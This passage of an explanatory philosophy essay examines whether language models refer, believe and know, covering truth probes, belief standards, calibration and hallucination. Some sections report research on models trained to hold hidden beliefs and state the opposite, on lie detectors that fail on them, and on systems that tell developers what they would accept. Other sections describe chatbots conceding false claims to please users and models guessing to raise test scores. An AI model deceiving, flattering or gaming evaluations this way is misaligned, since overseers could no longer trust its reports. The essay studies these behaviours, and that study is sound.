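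This answers Harnad's complaint for some words, because the symbols are no longer connected only to other symbols. But van Duijn and colleagues point out that most feedback reaches an agent as text, and that feedback changes the weights only if developers train the model further on the record of the agent's actions. They know of no study that has tested whether acting changes how a model represents meaning.

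Training a model on pictures may also help less than it seems to. Developers can do this by having the model predict which caption belongs to which picture, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model can match pictures with captions by learning which patterns of pixels occur with which words, and that task need not give its states the function of tracking the things in the pictures. Pictures matter even less for reference to Canberra. Alice has never been there either, and she didn't need to see a photograph of the city to refer to it.

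Adding cameras and tools doesn't change Searle's argument, since he had already imagined himself inside a robot. But his answer to the robot reply proves less than it seems to. A neuron at the back of the brain also receives only electrical signals, with nothing to show that they come from the eyes. If that doesn't stop a person's thoughts from being about what she sees, then the fact that the man in the robot doesn't know where its signals come from doesn't show that the robot's states are about nothing. Searle would reply that neurons have the right causal powers, but he would have to say what those powers are.

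Hattiangadi and Schoubye's demand for intentions still applies too, although acting affects the evidence for them. We have more reason to credit a goal to an agent that looks for a missing file, tries another folder when the first is empty and stops when it finds the file than to a model that only writes about files.

Some philosophers think the problem lies outside the machine. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that only the human side of a conversation with a model can make the model's words correct or incorrect. People challenge one another's claims, demand reasons and hold each other responsible for mistakes. A model's output becomes part of this practice, but the model makes no commitments and has no standing to lose. Fenoglio says greater capability can't change this, because the condition concerns a system's position among people, not its abilities. He leaves open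 whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

Accountability of this kind is plausibly part of making an assertion, and its absence may explain why a chatbot's promise seems hollow. It is much less plausible that having a state about something requires accountability. A dog that goes to the cupboard where its owner keeps the biscuits has a state about the cupboard, and a toddler can know where her shoes are before anyone asks her to justify it, though neither has made a commitment that others could hold them to.

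## Whether a model believes what it says

A mental state can be about Burundi without being a belief. Alice might wonder whether Burundi lies south of Rwanda, or suppose that it does for the sake of argument. Both are thoughts about Burundi, but neither requires her to believe that it lies south of Rwanda. Most philosophers hold that she must believe this to know it.

Knowing something requires believing it. Suppose a man's doctor writes to tell him that he has diabetes, but he decides that the laboratory mixed up the samples. The letter is right and he has excellent evidence, yet he doesn't know that he has diabetes, because he doesn't believe it.

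In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described an apparent counterexample to the view that knowledge requires belief. Jean, a French Canadian, is sure he knows no English history. When a friend quizzes him, he correctly says that Elizabeth I died in 1603. He thinks he is guessing, but he once learned the date and has forgotten learning it. Radford concluded that Jean knew the date without believing it.

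But something Jean retained, not chance, made him say 1603 instead of 1588, and it would probably make him say 1603 again next week. If that counts as a weak kind of belief, Radford's example shows only that people can know things they aren't confident of and wouldn't say they believed. Likewise, a chatbot may call its answer a guess or say it has no beliefs, but whether it believes the answer depends on what belief is.

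### Three accounts of belief

Representationalists hold that a belief is an inner state that represents something as true and guides behaviour. For example, Alice heads south to reach Burundi because she has an inner state that represents Burundi as lying to the south.

Dispositionalists identify belief with a pattern of tendencies. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Ruth Barcan Marcus, who held that someone believes something if she is disposed, given her desires and circumstances, to act as if it were true. Alice would turn south at the junction, answer "Burundi" in a quiz and correct a friend who said "Uganda". On this view, it doesn't matter how her brain produces these tendencies. Some dispositionalists, such as Eric Schwitzgebel, also include tendencies to have conscious experiences, and would treat something with only the other tendencies as a borderline believer.

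Interpretationists hold that anything has beliefs if attributing beliefs and desires to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald used this view in their argument about invented names. Dennett, a leading interpretationist, excluded thermometers by requiring that attributing beliefs and desires to a thing explain its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact does.

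The accounts usually agree about people, but they can disagree about machines. Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a table, might satisfy an interpretationist who saw only its conversation, but a representationalist who looked inside would find nothing that stood for Burundi's location.

### Robust representations, uncertain dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), examine language models under the main theories of representation and find strong evidence that the models meet the theories' conditions. Besides the Othello networks, they cite work showing that researchers could read the approximate locations of places and dates of events from the activity of Llama 2, a text-only model. They also describe a small network trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 makes 2. It first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After much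 more training, it used a general method that places the numbers on a circle and adds them there.

A network can represent a place without having a belief about it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) stresses that we need to find whole propositions in a network and the system's attitude to them. If features for "Burundi", "Rwanda" and "south" are all active, the network might be representing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, or that Rwanda is south of Burundi. It might also be supposing either proposition rather than judging it to be true.

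In 2024, Jiahai Feng and others made some progress on the first problem. They used one probe to find names in a network's activity, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name the network had bound to which country. Together, the probes recovered propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method works only for kinds of proposition that researchers choose in advance. Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log" that would list all of a system's important attitudes as they change. Lasting beliefs in the log would correspond to the network's weights, and momentary judgments would correspond to its activity.

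A belief also has to guide behaviour, and researchers can test this by changing the supposed belief. In one experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers found a middle layer of GPT-J that was important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and altered it so that the model said "Rome". The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which is what we would expect if the change had reached a belief. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", whereas a person who had come to believe that the tower was in Rome could normally use the belief in both directions.

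Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have the stable dispositions to act that belief and desire seem to require. A bare model only produces text. An agent can break a programming task into steps, write code, run tests and change its plan when the tests fail, so it is natural to say that it believes a certain function is broken and wants to fix it. Goldstein and Levinstein are cautious even about agents because an agent's goals come from a user's prompt, it usually starts each session without memories of earlier ones, and post-training may have given it a patchwork of tendencies that depend on the prompt's wording.

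The first two reasons seem weak. An employee who takes her goals from her manager still has beliefs about her work, and a patient who forgets each day overnight still has beliefs during the day. A model's weights also encode the same geography in every session. The patchwork is a more serious problem, because a disposition that changes whenever someone rephrases a question is a poor candidate for a belief.

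Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reach a firmer conclusion about agents with written memories, arguing that both dispositional accounts and Dennett's imply that such agents have beliefs and desires. Their example is Smallville, a simulated town where each agent had a file of its observations, plans and goals, which a language model used to choose the agent's next action. One agent, whose file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked what activities they wanted. If the argument is right, the believer is the whole agent, including its file, which leaves open whether a chatbot answering from its weights alone believes what it says.

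### How a truth probe works

Since chatbots can say things for many reasons, some researchers try to find out what a model believes without relying on what it says. They feed the model many sentences that they know to be true or false. For each sentence, they record the network's activity at one layer, usually at the last token, as a list of numbers, h. They then train a probe to tell the true sentences from the false ones using only these numbers. A common kind of probe calculates

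probability that the sentence is true = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, and the further a sentence's activity lies along it, the more confidently the probe classifies the sentence as true. Researchers hope the direction tracks the model's own distinction between truth and falsehood, so that the probe also works on new sentences.

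In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported high accuracy with probes trained in this way. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none contained "not". The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann added negated sentences. They recount in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that accuracy on common facts then fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, roughly what guessing would achieve. The probes did badly even after some training on other negated sentences.

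For example, suppose a probe detects only whether a city and a country commonly occur together as a capital and its country.

| Sentence | True? | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | yes | true |
| Paris is the capital of Spain | no | false |
| Paris is not the capital of France | no | true |
| Paris is not the capital of Spain | yes | false |

On the first two sentences nobody could tell this probe from one that detects truth.

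Collin Burns and others had tried to find beliefs without labelling any sentences as true or false. They looked for a direction that gave a sentence and its negation probabilities adding up to one, as a rational person's beliefs should. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was fragile too, and argued that too many other properties pass the same test. For example, if most Westerners accept a claim, they usually reject its negation, so a probe could track their opinion instead and still give coherent results.

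### Four standards for a belief inside a network

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an inner representation belief-like. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | Example of failing it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about settled facts the model ought to have learned | It marks "Paris is in France" as false |
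| Coherence | It respects logic and doesn't change when someone rephrases a claim | It marks "A is left of B" as true and "B is right of A" as false |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way across subjects | It works for cities but not for numbers |
| Use | The model draws on it to decide what to output | Changing it leaves the output as it was |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though people have false beliefs, because we want to explain why models succeed, and true beliefs would help explain that. They compare interpreting a model to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We start with plain matters, such as whether it is raining, and assume that she is mostly right about those. Only then can we discover where she is wrong.

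The standards also make up for one another's weaknesses. Researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, where truth coincides with what most people accept. They can check coherence even on unsettled questions. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent model would not represent both claims as true. However, a coherent representation may track something other than truth. To show that a model uses a representation, researchers have to intervene on the model, as in the Othello and Eiffel Tower experiments.

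Recent work suggests that probes still don't work equally well on different kinds of lies. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs and say the opposite, and checked those beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. The study also tested 31 models with prompts that told or tempted them to lie. On these prompted lies, four kinds of lie detector, including two probes of internal activity, worked better on more capable models. On the specially trained models, the two probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse. The probes may have learned to recognise some side effect of being prompted to lie rather than a conflict between belief and statement.

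A fourth detector, a judge that read the written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5. Cooney warns that the score is partly an artefact, because he had selected beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. He concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

This should also limit our confidence in studies that use similar tools. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) used classifiers of underlying belief to check whether models were sincere in denying sentience, and found that they were. If those classifiers share the weakness Cooney found, the result is only modest evidence that the denials are sincere.

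### One number behind sixteen answers

An interpretationist doesn't need probes, because on her view a belief only has to make good sense of behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, based an experiment on this view. They gave models descriptions of patients who might have chronic kidney disease, transcripts of a game in which players try to identify a hidden werewolf, and designs of social-science experiments whose results the models had to predict. Each set contained 500 cases, and the models answered 16 prompts about each.

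Some prompts were requests for a probability. Others were requests for a decision, and specified a probability threshold, how bad each kind of mistake would be, or the terms of a bet. These versions could be equivalent. If missing a case of kidney disease is twice as bad as ordering an unnecessary test, and p is the probability of disease, testing is worthwhile when 2p > 1 − p, which means when p is over one third. A rational agent would make the same choice if told to test anyone whose risk was over a third.

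Smolin and Wilder then tried to predict all the responses from one hidden number per case, z, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed that

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × (log-odds of z)

The ratio of a to b sets the threshold, and b determines how sharply the model's choices change around it. With a threshold of one third and b = 4, a model would recommend the test 94% of the time when z is 0.5 and 6% of the time when z is 0.2. With b = 1, the figures would be 67% and 33%, so we could predict its choices from its belief much less reliably.

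The researchers estimated z from one group of answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the results. For the strongest models, the predictions were also accurate for a type of instruction or a subject that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula.

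This is the best evidence so far that attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its behavior, but a simple medical formula could do well on part of the test. Suppose a hospital's software calculates a patient's risk and compares it with a threshold the doctor enters. The risk perfectly predicts the software's decision at every threshold, yet few people would say the software believes the patient is ill. Dennett could reply that the formula already explains the software better than beliefs would. We have no such simple explanation of a language model that can also reason about werewolves. The experiment therefore supports interpretationism more than representationalism, since a representationalist would still want to know whether the hidden number corresponds to anything inside the network.

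### One network, many characters

All those prompts addressed the model as an assistant. The same network will say that the Sun goes round the Earth if a user asks it to play a medieval astronomer, and will deny this if asked to play a modern teacher. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in 2023 that a chatbot is always playing a role, even when it acts as a helpful assistant. On this view, at most the character has beliefs, and it is a mistake to ask what the network itself believes.

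Their most telling example is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks several questions about it and then gives up. The chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. A person playing honestly would have had one object in mind from the start, but the chatbot may not have chosen one, so its earlier answers may not express any belief about the object.

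This doesn't carry over to everything a chatbot says. If it names Burundi every time we regenerate the answer, something fixed in the network is presumably producing that name. An actor who plays the astronomer also says that the Sun goes round the Earth, but we don't conclude that he has no beliefs about astronomy. It counts as acting because he goes back to his own views when the play ends. The question is whether a chatbot has anything similar to go back to.

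Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, and they suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so contradictions between conversations are no worse than disagreements between people. The other is that there is a single agent, which has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

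The first reply avoids the contradiction, but if we can invent a new believer whenever the answers change, no pattern of answers could count against the claim that models have beliefs. The reply is more convincing when we have evidence of where one believer ends and another begins. Smolin and Wilder looked for such evidence by letting a model reason for a while, splitting the conversation into copies and measuring each copy's beliefs separately. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully during reasoning, so the beliefs of one running conversation can differ from those we would attribute to the model in general.

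A third reply is that the assistant character is the network's default speaker, and the network returns to it unless someone asks for another. If this is right, the assistant's answers should stay the same when questions are reworded. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tries to separate a model's honesty from its accuracy, found that larger models' answers to related questions were more often consistent. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) tested whether models accept what follows from their other answers and reported that models can have consistent beliefs in this sense. It cautioned that consistency in answering questions may not extend to other behaviour.

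There is fairly good evidence that capable assistants give stable answers to questions of fact, but stable answers may not be honest. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine developers who train an AI to answer questions about the weather from a set of measurements. The developers want to know whether the sun was shining, but they can't observe it themselves. An honest system would report its own best estimate, but another system could report whatever the developers would judge to be true.

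If the developers' judgments are all correct during training, an honest system and one that says what the developers would accept get the same rewards. Their answers might differ only later, for example when a faulty instrument would fool the developers but not the system. Friedl and colleagues prove that training based only on feedback about behaviour cannot guarantee an honest system. The theorem doesn't show that a dishonest system is likely, but an assistant that answers consistently could still be telling people what they would accept.

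### How stated confidence responds to evidence

The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a state is a belief only if the believer can change it in response to strong evidence against it. A chatbot's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that at least its judgments within the conversation can still respond to evidence, because its activity changes when a user supplies new information.

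Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested how well language models respond to evidence. On the Bayesian view, beliefs come in degrees, which evidence should raise or lower. Evidence supports a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable, counts against it if it makes it less probable, and is irrelevant if the probability stays the same. The researchers asked two OpenAI models questions with different texts attached and had them state their confidence in their answers. These are the averages for GPT-4o on 200 trivia questions and 200 arithmetic problems.

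| Text attached to the question | What confidence should do | Confidence, trivia | Confidence, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (baseline) | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| Good evidence for the right answer | rise | 93.3% | 99.1% |
| Evidence for some other question | stay the same | 87.8% | 89.0% |
| Evidence altered to conflict with the right answer | fall | 86.6% | 88.3% |
| Right answer reached by luck or bad reasoning | rise little, if at all | 89.5% | 83.0% |

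Good evidence raised GPT-4o's confidence, as it should. But text about an unrelated question lowered its confidence almost as much as text that conflicted with the right answer. A person who became less sure of the capital of Australia after reading a paragraph about volcanoes would be distracted, since the paragraph gives no reason to doubt the answer.

The test is somewhat less damaging than it looks, because it measures the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives. If a misleading text persuades the model to switch to a wrong answer, it may reasonably be confident in that answer, and the average then mixes confidence in different answers. On trivia, though, GPT-4o mostly didn't switch. It answered 94% of the questions correctly without any text and 86% with the conflicting text. Its answers therefore seem a better guide to any beliefs it had than the percentages it attached to them.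 GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that newer models may be more coherent.

### A model that denies what it relies on

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether 1900 was a leap year, and it correctly says no. The user insists that it must have been, because 1900 is divisible by four. The chatbot apologises and agrees. The user then asks how many days passed between 1 February and 1 March 1900. The chatbot answers 28, which is right only if 1900 was not a leap year.

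A representationalist would want to know what produced the number 28. The chatbot may have given the usual length of February without using anything about 1900. To check, we could ask about 1904, which was a leap year. If it says 29 for 1904 and 28 for 1900, it is distinguishing between the years. We could then look inside for a state that represents 1900 as an ordinary year, check whether it persists during the apology, and alter it. If altering it changed both the original "no" and the 28, we would have good reason to say that the chatbot believed 1900 was not a leap year and went on believing it while saying the opposite. If the two answers depended on separate states, as they might in a network where an edit moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome affects questions asked in only one direction, there might be no single belief behind them.

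The chatbot's conflicting tendencies are a difficulty for a dispositionalist. It tends to deny that 1900 was a leap year when asked neutrally, to agree that it was when someone insists, and to calculate as if it wasn't. Chalmers suggests treating unstable answers as what Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", where someone has some of the usual tendencies but not enough for a definite yes or no. But people we count as believers often have conflicts like this. An employee whose boss insists that 1900 was a leap year may agree with him and then prepare the accounts with a 28-day February. We say she believes it wasn't a leap year, because her wish to avoid an argument explains why she agreed. The chatbot would be a similar case only if it had something like a stable tendency to please people, which Goldstein and Levinstein suggest but don't claim to have established.

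An interpretationist would compare explanations of the whole exchange. If the user had changed the chatbot's mind, it should have answered 29. If it believed that 1900 was not a leap year and was inclined to agree with users, it should have apologised and then answered 28, as it did. One exchange is not enough evidence, because a chatbot with no settled view could also have produced it by chance. But suppose the same thing happened with hundreds of facts, and the chatbot conceded only when someone insisted, while its calculations stayed correct. Dennett would then say that it believed those facts, whatever the network looked like inside.

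The same follow-up questions matter on all three accounts, and if the results were this orderly, the chatbot would probably count as believing that 1900 was not a leap year on all three. If the calculations were reliable but the network had no shared state behind them, the chatbot would still have the belief on Dennett's account but not on the representationalist's.

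## Whether true answers amount to knowledge

Suppose a chatbot does believe, correctly, that Canberra is the capital of Australia. It may then know this in a lightweight sense that requires only true belief. When we ask how many students in a class know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, we seem to be asking only how many would answer "Vienna". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), which gives this example, reports that some philosophers recognise this lightweight kind of knowledge, while others think we are just using the word "know" loosely.

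Most philosophers who accept lightweight knowledge also accept a more demanding kind, which someone who believes a coin will land heads and happens to be right doesn't have. The traditional analysis rules out such lucky beliefs by requiring that a belief be justified as well as true. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that justified true belief still isn't enough for knowledge.

Similar examples are much older than his. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770, imagined travellers looking for water on a hot day. They walk towards what looks like water. It is a mirage, but when they reach the spot they find water under a rock. Before they arrived, they believed there was water there, they were right, and they had the evidence of their eyes. Yet they didn't seem to know it, because their belief was true only by luck. Philosophers have proposed many ways to rule out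 such luck, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* reports no general agreement on any of them.

A chatbot can be in the travellers' position. The capital of Kazakhstan was called Astana until March 2019, when the government renamed it Nur-Sultan, and it became Astana again in September 2022. Suppose a model with no search tool, whose training text ended in 2018, is asked today for the capital of Kazakhstan and answers "Astana". The answer is right and the model's sources were excellent, but the model would have said the same in 2020, when that answer was wrong.

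### One true answer under several theories

We can see how much the choice of theory matters by applying the main ones to "Canberra" and "Astana", assuming that the model believes each answer.

Whether the model's belief about Canberra is justified depends on what justification is. Internalists think it depends only on the believer's own states, such as her experiences and the evidence she can reflect on. A chatbot can offer reasons, for example that the Australian parliament meets in Canberra, but it might produce them only after answering, without having relied on them. In a human example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ingrid has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, but she ignores it and comes to believe the neighbourhood is dangerous only because she sees a black cat there.

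Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, argue that language models have neither beliefs nor justification, and that crediting them with human-like knowledge is a category mistake. They propose the term "knowledgeS", with the S standing for "simulated", for what models produce. Much of their argument assumes that belief is a mental state machines cannot have, so it won't persuade anyone who accepts a less demanding account of belief. If justification means being able to give reasons, their standard for it is also high. Most people know that five plus five is ten but have never tried to justify it and wouldn't know where to start.

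In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't give reasons for it. Beliefs based on good eyesight meet this standard, unlike those based on wishful thinking. Krzanowski and Lipińska set this theory aside but acknowledge that it could allow animals and machines to have knowledge.

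Reliabilists have to say which process must be reliable, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the generality problem. Suppose a model correctly answers 99% of questions about capitals, 85% of questions about geography and 40% of questions about obscure people. The process behind its answer about Canberra could be described as answering questions about capitals, about geography or in general. The first is very reliable, and the last may not be. The same problem arises for people, since someone can have an excellent memory for places and a terrible one for names, but it is worse for chatbots because their accuracy varies so much between subjects that look alike to a user.

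Simple reliabilism also gives the wrong result about Astana. Very few countries have renamed their capitals since 2018, so a model whose answers match the texts from that year will nearly always be right about capitals.

Nozick (1981) tried to deal with luck directly by requiring a belief to track the truth. His two main conditions are:

1. If the claim were false, the person would not believe it.
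2. If the claim were true, she would believe it, even if circumstances were slightly different.

Nozick had to refine his conditions for knowledge because of cases like that of a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe he was well. But she does know he is well, because she can see him. Nozick therefore asked what she would believe if her grandson were ill and she used the same method, looking at him.

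The model's answer about Astana fails the first condition. If the government had not restored the old name, a model using the same method would still have said "Astana". Canberra is harder to judge because we have to decide how Australia might have had a different capital. If the founders had chosen another site more than a century ago, books would name that city and the model would too. If the government had moved last month, the model would still say "Canberra". Nozick tells us to consider the situation most like the actual one, and it isn't obvious which of these two is closer.

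An atlas that Alice memorised at school has the same weakness, but she would probably hear about the move on the news. Her beliefs about capitals can therefore still change when the capitals do. A model without a search tool loses that connection when training ends. Facts that change often, such as who holds an office or what something costs, are therefore the clearest cases in which a model can be right without tracking anything. The date of a model's training makes no difference to arithmetic, which doesn't change.

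The second condition can fail too. If a model answers "Canberra" when we ask politely and "Sydney" when we ask in a hurry, it doesn't track the fact, even when its answer happens to be right.

Ernest Sosa addresses the problem of luck with an example from archery. A skilful archer's arrow is blown off course by one gust of wind and back onto the target by another. The shot was skilful, but it didn't hit the target because of the archer's skill. For Sosa, knowledge is belief that is true because of the believer's ability. A model that answers "Canberra" because training gave it a stable ability to answer such questions could meet this condition. The answer "Astana" is more like the arrow, because one renaming of the city made it false and another made it true again.

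Linda Zagzebski's account of knowledge is stricter than Sosa's. She holds that knowledge comes from acts of intellectual virtue, which require a motive to reach the truth as well as success in reaching it. The success must also result from the virtue. In her example, a judge follows an impeccable procedure but convicts the wrong man because somebody faked the evidence. If someone then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, the right man goes to prison, but not because of the judge's virtue. A model that can reach the truth but has no motive to do so could meet Sosa's conditions but not Zagzebski's.

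Timothy Williamson doubts that we can break knowledge down into belief plus other ingredients. He treats it as a basic mental state that a person can be in only if the claim is true, and uses it to explain belief and evidence. This gives us no checklist to apply to a machine, but Williamson does think that knowledge explains behaviour that true belief doesn't. In his example, a burglar spends all night ransacking a house because he knows there is a diamond in it. If he had only a true belief, based on a false reason, he might have discovered the mistake and left. Knowledge tends to survive new information better than a belief that is true by luck. A chatbot that abandons "Canberra" whenever a user insists on "Sydney" doesn't show this persistence, although its calculations might, as with the leap year.

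| Theory | What it requires | "Canberra" | "Astana", from text ending in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified true belief | Good reasons | Yes, if its training counts as evidence | Also yes, which is Gettier's objection |
| Reliabilism (Goldman) | A process that usually yields truths | Yes, if the process is answering questions about capitals | Yes, on the simple version |
| Tracking (Nozick) | It would not believe this if it were false | Probably | No |
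| Virtue (Sosa) | Truth reached through ability | Probably | No |
| Virtue (Zagzebski) | The same, with a motive to reach the truth | Only if it has such a motive | No |
| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | A mental state that is possible only if the claim is true | Unclear | No |

The two columns differ most for theories designed to exclude luck. None of these theories explicitly rules out knowledge in systems trained on text, and those that make it hardest to attain require something like reasons or motives.

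### Reliable without knowing why

Keith Lehrer thought a process could be perfectly reliable and still not produce knowledge. In his 1990 thought experiment, a surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head. The device measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees Fahrenheit. He is right, as he always is, but he has no idea why he has such thoughts and has never checked them against a thermometer. Lehrer says that Mr Truetemp doesn't know the temperature.

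A language model can look like Mr Truetemp. Training has adjusted its weights so that it outputs the right capital, and the model needn't have information about how its weights were adjusted. If Lehrer is right, a high score on geography questions is not enough for knowledge.

People's reactions to the case depend partly on what else they have just read. In 2008 Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg found that people were more willing to say that Truetemp knew after reading about someone who made a lucky guess, and less willing after reading about someone who clearly had knowledge. So the case is weak evidence by itself.

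We also shouldn't demand too much of Truetemp. Most of us can't say when we learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and hardly anyone can explain how memory stores it. But we have a long record of checking what we remember, and some memories feel firmer than others. If Truetemp compared his thoughts with a thermometer every day for a month, it would be natural to say that he then knew the temperature, even though he still had no idea about the device.

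Sosa allows for both reactions by distinguishing animal knowledge, which requires only that a belief be true because of the believer's ability, from reflective knowledge, which also requires a reliable view of one's own reliability. Truetemp has at most animal knowledge. To find out whether a model could have reflective knowledge, we have to ask whether anything in it distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't.

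### Signs that a model can tell what it knows

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true. They compared the probability the model gave to "true" with how often the answers were right. A system is well calibrated if the two agree, so that about 80 of every 100 answers it rates at 80% are correct. The larger models were well calibrated on many kinds of question if the researchers asked in a suitable format.

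The researchers also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before proposing an answer. The predictions partly carried over to new subjects but were less well calibrated there. The predicted chance of success rose when the researchers supplied a document containing the answer, as we would expect of a system that estimates what it can get right.

Calibration alone does not show knowledge. Someone who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads is perfectly calibrated but never knows how the coin will land. Calibration becomes useful when the system's confidence is also high on questions it gets right and low on questions it gets wrong. Post-training can worsen calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before post-training but much less closely afterwards.

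Javier Ferrando and others looked for the source of such self-assessment inside the network. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), they used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into separate features, and found some features that responded to names the model recognised and others that responded to names it didn't. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names made the model refuse to answer questions about well-known people and things, while strengthening those for recognised names made it invent details about unfamiliar ones.

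Recognising a person's name is different from knowing a particular fact about them. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper he didn't write. The researchers suggested that the familiar name had switched off the model's tendency to reply "I don't know". People make this mistake too, for instance when they feel sure of a film star's age because her face is so familiar.

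A model may also encode more knowledge than its answers show. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Zorik Gekhman and others measured a model's knowledge of a fact by how often a scoring method ranked a right answer above a wrong one when the two were paired. They scored answers first by the model's probability of producing them, and then with a probe trained on its internal activity. Across three small open models, the probe's scores showed about 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than the models' own output. For some questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

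This resembles someone who can't recall an actor's name but picks it out of a list at once. We would usually say that she knew the name but couldn't bring it to mind. The comparison depends on whether the model itself uses the information, and a probe might extract information that the network never uses. For a reliabilist, the result also shows that the processes that rank and produce answers can differ in reliability. The model's output then understates what its weights hold, whereas the usual worry is that it overstates it.

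### Why models guess

Models that have some information about their own accuracy still hallucinate, meaning they make fluent, confident statements that are false or made up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces this to both stages of training.

Their argument about pretraining concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. A model that has learned English spelling can correct a word it has never seen, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from her name. The researchers built on Turing's method of using the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model gives a date even when it has no basis for one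 because it has learned to write as people do, and people who write down a birthday usually state a date.

This doesn't make hallucination unavoidable, because a system can say that it doesn't know. The second half of the argument explains why models so often don't. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 10% chance of being right can expect 0.1 points from a guess and nothing from admitting ignorance, so any guess that might be right raises its expected score. Developers who choose between models by their scores on such tests will tend to choose ones that guess.

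Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t at 0.75, a mistake loses three points. A model with a 90% chance of being right can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points from answering. With a 30% chance, it can expect 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so it does better not to answer.

OpenAI illustrated the difference with two of its models' results on SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions chosen to be difficult.

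| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that counted only right answers would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-thinking-mini, though the two gave nearly the same number of them. When GPT-5-thinking-mini gave an answer, it was right 46% of the time, against 24% for o4-mini, so its correct answers came from a process almost twice as reliable. A reliabilist who requires a process to be right most of the time would still deny that either model knew the answers to questions of this kind.

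Organisations calculate hallucination rates differently, so reported figures should be interpreted with care. In November 2025 the company Artificial Analysis gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hallucination rate of 88% on a test of specialised facts. The model answered more than half the questions correctly, a better score than its rivals. The 88% was the share of the remaining questions on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining, so about 40% of its responses overall were wrong.

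These figures are for models from 2025, and both tests use deliberately hard questions, so neither measures how often a current chatbot is wrong about capital cities. They do show that a model can answer more questions correctly without becoming more likely to say when it doesn't know the answer. The second improvement would matter more to someone deciding whether to believe a particular answer.

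### Indifference to truth

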